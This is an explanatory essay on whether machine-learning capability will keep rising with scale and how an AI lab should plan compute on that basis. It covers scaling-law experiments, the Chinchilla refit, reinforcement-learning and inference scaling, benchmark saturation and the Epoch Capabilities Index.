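# Will Machine Learning Keep Growing More Powerful, and Should an AI Lab Plan on It?

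## The claim, its versions and the decisions that rest on it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and are known in the field as labs. Over the past decade, the labs have improved their models largely by scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. Several labs have staked their business on the expectation that scaling will keep working.

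Researchers disagree about how much more powerful machine learning will become. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use "AI will keep getting more powerful" for claims that differ considerably in strength. A lab that signs contracts for data centres needs to know which of these claims it is relying on.

### Training and running a model

A modern model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Text or other data enters as numbers, passes through the layers and comes out as a prediction. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training means giving the network an example, measuring the error in its prediction, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating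 this over billions or trillions of examples. Programmers don't write the model's knowledge into it by hand. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict very large amounts of text, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular purpose. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then shapes the model for use. Its most important technique at present is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring can be automatic for mathematics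 and code, where a program can check whether an answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests, but not for a novel or a business plan.

Inference means running a finished model, whether for paying customers or for the lab's own researchers. "Reasoning" models use much more of it than older models did because they write out long intermediate working before they answer. The same survey found that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during inference. "Scaling" in 2026 therefore differs somewhat from "scaling" in 2020, which matters to anyone extrapolating a trend that starts in 2020.

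All of these activities consume compute, or computing power, which people measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP), chips, the electrical power of data centres or money. Data and better algorithms matter too, but compute is easier to count, as OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* pointed out in 2018. OpenAI added that, within many domains, more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", and most of the later argument is about whether it actually does.

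### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version, continued growth, is that capability will keep rising by some measure. Few people in the field deny it, partly because slow improvement on a single test would make it true. The choice of measure matters a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do better on tests before release than in real use, so capability could keep rising on the tests while an employer noticed little improvement.

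A stronger version, predictable growth, holds that capability rises with resources along a curve that a lab can draw in advance. In his blog post *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it (Altman, 2025). This can be written as I = a · log R, where I is intelligence, R is resources and a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in R then raises I by the same amount, whether R starts at a million dollars or a billion.

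One problem with the formula is that intelligence has no natural unit. If we can choose any scale, we can make almost any rising curve look logarithmic. The claim has a definite meaning only once someone fixes a measure, as researchers do when they fit scaling laws to a model's error in predicting text. A smooth average can also hide jumps in particular skills. For instance, models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

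The strongest version of the claim is that present methods, with more resources and ordinary refinements, will be sufficient to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary. Altman, who calls the term weakly defined, uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, prefers to talk of a "country of geniuses in a data center", with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners.

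Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, accepts continued growth but rejects sufficiency. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", though he also said the systems would continue to improve. An update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported his clarification that scaling will keep delivering improvements and won't stall, but that something important will still be missing. He thinks this is the human ability to generalise, which means learning something from little data and applying it in new situations. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would supply it.

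Amodei, by contrast, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026) that he saw a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. He also had a hunch, at closer to even odds, that it would take only one to three. He thinks pre-training and RL may be enough, but he has a little doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

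Sutskever expects that in 5 to 20 years a system will learn as well as a person does, so the two men's dates overlap. They differ more on what to spend money on until then. If sufficiency holds, a lab does well to put most of its resources into larger runs of the known recipe. If it fails, the lab also has to search for another recipe. Sutskever observed that companies find such research much harder to fund than scaling, which gave them a low-risk way to invest.

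### Where the argument came from

Amodei traces his view to an internal document from 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its thesis was that clever new techniques matter much less than researchers suppose, and that a short list of ingredients matters a great deal. Speaking to Patel from memory, he gave seven:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data and the breadth of its distribution
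- the length of training
- an objective that can "scale to the moon", so that a larger model still has something to learn from it
- normalisation and conditioning, which he counted as the last two and which keep the calculations numerically stable as the network grows.

Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal in RL is another. The memo wasn't specifically about language, since robotics and game-playing systems were as prominent at the time. Amodei therefore sees the recent progress in RL as another instance of the old hypothesis. He says Anthropic finds that performance rises with the logarithm of training time on a wide range of RL tasks, and that other companies have published the same pattern for mathematics contests. He illustrates the item about breadth with GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly to other text. GPT-2 learned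 from a wide scrape of the web and began to do things it had never seen done, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in roughly the right proportion.

A list this broad is hard to refute. When more compute fails to help, a defender can always answer that the data was too narrow or the objective was wrong. The hypothesis is useful as advice on where to look for gains, but it doesn't specify how fast they will come or where they will end.

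The reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made a case similar to Amodei's from the history of AI. Chess programmers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same pattern some twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, first in a competition in the 1970s and then across the field. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors with neural networks.

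Sutton's explanation is that the available compute hardly changes within a single research project, so building in human knowledge improves results. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it (he names search and learning) overtake the hand-built ones, which have by then plateaued.

Amodei calls the two arguments basically the same, but Sutton's essay gives less support to a lab's spending plans than that suggests. It describes which kind of method won in four fields, and four prominent successes can't show how often scaling disappointed. Its argument also relies on the falling price of computation, whereas labs today increase their compute partly by spending more, which no one can do indefinitely. And a reader can accept the whole essay and still expect some other general method to replace the language model. Sutton himself has doubts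 about language models, as Patel reminded Amodei.

### From a trend to a decision

A lab needs a chain of inferences to get from a past trend in capability to a purchasing decision. It uses the trend to forecast what its models will be able to do, and uses that forecast to predict how much customers will pay for them and how much harm they could cause. *Three Observations* covers the commercial half of this chain. It says that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially". Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

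The argument depends mostly on the claim about value. If each equal step in capability costs ten times the last, spending on it makes sense only when the returns grow about as fast. Together, Altman's formula and his claim about value imply that value grows more than in proportion to spending, which is a claim about the economy that doesn't depend on the unit used to measure intelligence. Altman supports his claim about falling prices with a figure, a drop of about 150 times in the price per token (the small unit of text in which labs price their models) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He gives no figure for the claim about value, and no training experiment could provide one.

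Each link can fail while the others hold. The trend may be partly an illusion if models saw the test questions in training. Even if the trend is real, it may slow because the inputs run short or yield less, or accelerate because AI systems start to speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible by 2030 and finds little expert consensus on which outcome is most likely.

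Capability may also arrive without the revenue, which is the failure that worries Amodei most. He is fairly confident about the technology but much less confident about how quickly the rest of the economy will adopt it, because a large company has to put a new tool through legal, security and compliance checks before its staff can use it. He told Patel that trillions in revenue might follow a "country of geniuses" after one or two years, or possibly as many as five.

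Dangerous capabilities need a separate forecast. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A model can gain a dangerous capability like this with no visible change in sales, and a smooth curve of average performance won't show when that will happen.

Even if a forecast is correct, people can disagree about how much compute a lab should buy. Patel argued to Amodei that someone who expects a country of geniuses so soon should want every chip he can get. Amodei replied that if the geniuses, or the revenue, came a year late, a lab that had bought for the earlier date would be bankrupt. That is a good answer for compute that serves customers, but a weaker one for research compute, because a lab could set its geniuses to improving AI without waiting for sales. Amodei's response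 on research compute was that it has diminishing returns, the same logarithmic relationship discussed earlier.

### Compute and openness

The compute decision has three parts: how much to buy, when, and how to divide it between research and customers. Timing is difficult because a data centre takes a year or two to build, so an order placed in early 2026 has to anticipate demand in 2027 or later. Amodei gave the example of a lab that buys $1 trillion of compute a year and then takes in $800 billion, which no hedge could save. The lab only partly controls the division, because it fixes the total first and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. Lower demand than expected leaves researchers with plenty of compute but loses the company money, while higher demand makes the company a profit and leaves research short. Altman's September 2025 post *Abundant Intelligence* leans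 towards building. It sets the goal of a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and it makes the benefits conditional on AI staying "on the trajectory that we think it will".

Openness, which OpenAI's founders were already debating in their early emails, covers several separate choices, and a lab may well be open in one respect and closed in the others. It can publish its methods or keep them to itself, as Sutskever does when he declines to describe his ideas about generalisation. It can release a model's weights for anyone to download, which helps researchers and firms with few resources, but it can't recall the weights afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. If it keeps the weights, it still has to decide who can use the model through its servers, and on what terms. Even this access gives away some capability, because others can train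 a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. A lab also has to decide how much to reveal about what its model can do. Sutskever expects that when some company finds the missing piece, its product will show rivals that "something different is possible" without showing them how to copy it, and that this will be enough to start them searching.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the chain. Training experiments test whether growth is predictable, but only for the measure they track. The record of released models shows whether there is a trend and whether its pace has changed. Counts of chips, power, data and money indicate how long these inputs can keep growing, and so how far ahead a lab may extrapolate the trend. Sufficiency is mostly a matter for theoretical argument because nobody can yet run the experiment. Surveys of researchers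 add a collective guess, and one can check how accurate past guesses were. Safety tests and records of misuse inform the forecast of danger. Revenue and adoption figures measure demand, but they cover very few years. When Amodei spoke in February 2026, he was deciding whether to extrapolate tenfold annual growth from three years of Anthropic's revenue, which rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

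## Training experiments that relate performance to scale

Predictable growth is the only one of the three versions of the claim that researchers can test directly. They train many small models that differ in size and in the amount of training data, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how well a much larger model will perform. They can then check the prediction by training the larger model. Researchers call the curve a scaling law, although it is only a fit to observed results.

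In most of these experiments, "performance" means loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about one in seven, for the right token.

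### Kaplan and Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which came mostly from OpenAI and which Amodei co-wrote, set the pattern for later experiments. It reports results for Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, ranging in size from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters, with plenty of data, cut the loss by about 5%. When compute was divided optimally between model size and data, the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.050, where C is training compute. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. This fits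 Amodei's view that clever design matters less than raw inputs.

The same fit implied that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Labs did build much larger models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. They found the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest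 loss. Finally, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. All three methods implied that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. Chinchilla was more than four times larger than any model in the fit, so this tested whether the result held at a larger scale. They acknowledge, though, that they had only two comparable runs at large scale.

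### How fast loss falls with compute

The formula that they fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because nobody can be certain of the next word in a text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss. The experimenters estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β from their runs.

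Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with about 1% less data. The larger size lowers the first penalty by about α per cent, and the smaller amount of data raises the second by about β per cent. At the best split these changes cancel out:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two penalties therefore keep a constant ratio as the budget grows, which means that N^α grows in proportion to D^β. Since the product ND grows in proportion to C, it follows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting N into the first penalty shows that it falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The second penalty falls at the same rate, so

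L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

A lab has to multiply its compute by 2^(1/α + 1/β) to halve the reducible loss. This factor depends heavily on the exponents α and β, and the published values contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. The table gives their results and those for the 2020 law.

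| Fit | Exponents | Loss falls as | What halves | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 on compute | C^−0.050 | total loss | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | C^−0.154 | reducible loss | about 91 times |
| The same fit, unrounded | α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849 | C^−0.155 | reducible loss | about 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 | C^−0.178 | reducible loss | about 49 times |

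Each exponent in the refit has a standard error of about 0.02. If both are off by that much in the same direction, halving the reducible loss could take from 40 to 62 times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

The figure of a million, which looks far gloomier than the others, isn't directly comparable with them because Kaplan's 2020 law has no irreducible term and so treats all of the loss as removable. With Chinchilla's size and data, the refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible and about 0.16 is removable. Multiplying the compute by 49 would halve the removable part and lower the total by 4%. Kaplan's law is more optimistic about total loss. It predicts an 18% fall for the same increase in compute and allows the total to halve eventually, which the refitted formula rules out however much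 compute is used. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends had to level off eventually because language is never fully predictable.

### Why the fits disagree

The published Chinchilla formula was wrong because of a rounding error and a mistake in the fitting program. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best values. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Besiroglu and colleagues became suspicious partly because the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. For a model like Chinchilla, the faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind actually used. The paper's practical advice still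 held because DeepMind had reached it independently by two other methods.

Researchers have explained the disagreement with Kaplan in more than one way. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets and found three other causes: the computational cost of the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up phase at the start of training, and optimiser settings that need to change with scale. After correcting for these, they got Chinchilla's result and found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential.

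*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and to their use of mostly small models. They left out the parameters that translate tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of the total in a small model. Data simulated from Chinchilla's formula, with the same counting method and the same small sizes, gives an exponent for model size close to Kaplan's 0.73. This explanation overlaps with the earlier one, since both concern details that matter a lot in a small model and very little in a large one.

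The episode is slightly alarming for a lab. Both teams had smooth curves, but the field followed the 2020 curve and built models about four times too large for their compute budgets.

### From loss to useful skill

A model's loss corresponds only loosely to its performance on the tasks people buy it for. Chinchilla's and Gopher's exam scores were almost eight points apart, although the refitted formula gives them losses of 1.97 and 2.00, a difference of little more than 1%.

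OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to predict both a model's loss and its performance on tasks. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code, using models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very close. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. It registered these forecasts before training ended. Most were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

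A prediction made in advance is much stronger evidence than a curve drawn afterwards. However, OpenAI's prediction left out the 15 hardest problems, because estimating a trend in the pass rate requires small models to solve a problem at least occasionally. The method therefore can't predict skills that present models lack entirely, which are usually the ones a lab most wants to know about. OpenAI also wrote that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

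Skills that appear suddenly at some scale are called emergent abilities, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether they are real. Sceptics argue that the scoring method creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 95%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. A score that gave partial credit would show gradual improvement.

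A related problem makes scores on multiple-choice tests hard to predict from scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the probability that a model puts on the wrong options. A model can put more probability on the right answer and still get the question wrong, because the probability it puts on one of the wrong answers has grown too.

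Better scoring solves only part of the problem. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, report that some abilities stay "stubbornly emergent" whatever the metric. They also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had claimed reliable scaling, and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a curve that one could extrapolate. On the other 28, scores were noisy, jumped, showed no trend, rose and fell, or got worse with scale. Results also depended on the experimental setup. When two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life, one found a clean trend and the other found a curve that changed direction. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

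Models may still have improved on the tasks outside the 39%, but noisily or abruptly. The second group's models were also small, with at most a billion parameters, and some tasks may show no trend only because the models spanned too narrow a range. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) measured forecasting errors on 66 tasks. A standard S-shaped curve missed the true accuracy by 3.56 percentage points on average, while a neural network trained on other models' training records missed by 1.99. Errors of that size are tolerable in a forecast of average ability, but they could hide a failure on a specific skill that a safety team cares about.

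Some researchers avoid the problem by predicting capability from loss rather than from compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which models with the same loss had the same capability, even with different architectures, provided they were trained on the same data. Labs usually change their data between model generations, so this condition often won't hold. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), other work has found substantial differences in capability between models with nearly identical loss.

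Post-training further weakens the link between pre-training compute and performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that finished models with similar pre-training compute score very differently because developers train them so differently afterwards. It therefore estimates the best score that a given amount of pre-training compute can support, which is perhaps more useful for setting a budget.

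### Reinforcement learning

Labs would like a scaling law for RL too. The largest published attempt is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

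R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and R(C) is the pass rate after RL training using compute C. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In their main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. They did the same for a larger model, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Both predictions are impressive, but they extend the curve by a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 covered a factor of a thousand or more.

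The curve also flattens much sooner than the pre-training curves do. The best recipe had a B of about 2 in one set of comparisons, which means that a model goes from 1% to 99% of its possible gain as compute rises a hundredfold. The same increase in pre-training compute would remove a little over half of the reducible loss.

An S-shaped curve has a ceiling whatever the data look like, so fitting one doesn't by itself show that performance will plateau. But Khatri and colleagues chose it because it gave more stable fits than a power law, and the longer runs did bend as it predicted. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which models a common RL algorithm mathematically, derives a plateau from the training process itself.

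The performance ceiling depends on the model, the training recipe and the set of problems, so a lab can raise it. In one early comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger change than the difference of about 0.02 between repeat runs of the final recipe. Longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a lab that relied only on short runs could choose the wrong recipe.

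It is less clear how far the gains carry over to other work. The predictions were for scores on 1,000 problems held back from the collection used for training. Scores on a separate mathematics contest rose similarly, but in runs with small batches (fewer problems per training step), scores on outside tests stalled while scores on the held-back problems kept improving.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two mid-sized open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

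Cheng and colleagues also looked at what RL changes within a single subject. Usually, and especially in mathematics, the trained model was more likely to solve a problem on its first try but solved fewer problems than the original model when each had 1,024 tries. This suggests that RL partly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which would explain a ceiling on performance. One exception was BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved. Training raised the first-try rate there from 3.8% to 9.9% and the rate over 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers also used a strategy absent from the original's answers to the same question, though some of these strategies may have been rare in the original rather than new, since it was sampled only 16 times per question. The experiments used only 200 training steps,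 so the results don't establish what a lab's far longer runs would do.

Amodei reports logarithmic gains from RL at Anthropic, a trend that has no ceiling. Outsiders can't check this claim by the company about its own models without the underlying runs. The gains are also compatible with an S-curve. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the middle of an S-curve is close to a straight line, and with B = 2 it climbs from 10% of the possible gain to 90% over a ninefold increase in compute. A lab in that stretch would see steady gains and have little warning of where they end. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports this difficulty, since the data barely constrained the ceiling within the range of compute available for its experiments. Anthropic may avoid the problem by constantly adding new tasks and larger models, in which case its straight line describes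 a succession of S-curves and depends on the supply of both.

### Longer reasoning at inference

A lab can also use compute when the model answers a question. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to study this with a single model, s1-32B. The experimenters shortened the model's thinking by cutting it off and forcing an answer, and lengthened it by stopping the model from finishing and adding the word "Wait", which prompted it to go on. They found that accuracy rose with the amount of thinking.

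The gains from more computation per question shrink, and the point at which they level off depends on the task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 open models and finds that accuracy on easier mathematics tests levels off below about 10^16 operations per question. On a hard mathematics contest and a set of graduate-level science questions, it levels off only at much higher amounts of computation. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve. Because the paper compares different models, it doesn't show how any one of them would perform with more time.

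Too much reasoning may even make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks when a model changes its answer, and finds that longer reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers. Longer reasoning is also more expensive, since an answer of 8,000 tokens costs 16 times as much as one of 500. Unlike training costs, this cost recurs with every question, so the gain from longer reasoning has to be worth the price each time.

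### How far a fitted curve reaches

The experiments give good evidence that a lab can predict the loss of a much larger pre-training run if it keeps its method and type of data fixed. It can also predict, with less confidence, the average score on tasks that small models can already partly do. RL curves can't be extrapolated as far.

Forecasts become less reliable outside the range of a lab's experiments, and that range includes the ratio of data to parameters as well as model size. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to models that all had the same ratio, then tested them on models with other ratios. Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss, and Kaplan's only 50%. This matters commercially because small models are cheaper to run, so a lab with many customers has a reason to train them on far more data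 than Chinchilla's formula recommends.

Scaling laws may be unreliable even when extrapolated to more compute, the direction of most interest. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data at high compute but left it out of their formula, and they warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher, trained within two years of that calculation, used about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is within that range.

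A fitted curve cannot predict a method that nobody has tried yet. Chinchilla improved on Gopher at equal compute by training a smaller model on more data, and this improvement could not have been predicted from the 2020 curve. Fitted curves also can't show whether present methods lack the ingredient Sutskever thinks is missing, because we would expect loss to fall smoothly whether or not those methods can ever learn as people do.

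Economic value doesn't appear in any of these formulas, so they leave Altman's argument for continued investment untested.

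## The measured record of released models

Scaling laws describe models that researchers train for experiments. To measure whether, and how fast, released models have become more capable, people mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer measure further improvement.

### A benchmark that filled up

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% at the start of 2026. By June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%.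 In September, about 14 months after the tier opened, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The first and last scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 was faulty, the launch score would have been closer to 9% than 5%, which barely affects the comparison.

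A benchmark can no longer rank the best models once they all reach the top score, because, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Likewise, a benchmark that is too hard cannot rank models that all score near zero. Someone who followed only FrontierMath Tier 4 would have seen very little progress in 2025, a rapid rise in the first half of 2026 and then a halt. The halt would have meant only that Epoch had run out of problems, and the rapid rise could have come from steady improvement across the range of ability the test could measure.

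### Many benchmarks in one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by putting 41 benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone, without using release dates or compute. Models tested on several benchmarks make the others comparable. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and Epoch can take that into account when it rates a newer model tested only on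 the second.

Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it adjusts for known errors in a test, according to its *Included benchmarks* page. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two.

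The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It reached 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. The score rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Progress in public models therefore clearly sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

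The formula converts a year's gain of fourteen points into benchmark scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so that gain takes a model from 50% to about 75%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same gain takes a model from 50% to 95%. A second gain of the same size would add less than five percentage points on ARC-AGI because the benchmark would be nearly saturated.

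Whether "steady" progress is linear or exponential depends on the unit. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase in task length. Altman's logarithmic formula has the same weakness, because it also depends on the unit.

The index also has the flaws of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Epoch runs its own tests to limit cherry-picking by developers, but that doesn't help when a model has trained on material resembling the test. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit covered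 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Contamination raises scores and broken checks lower them, so a model's score may be too high or too low.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

The public record leaves out models that labs have not released. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It found that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models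 alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

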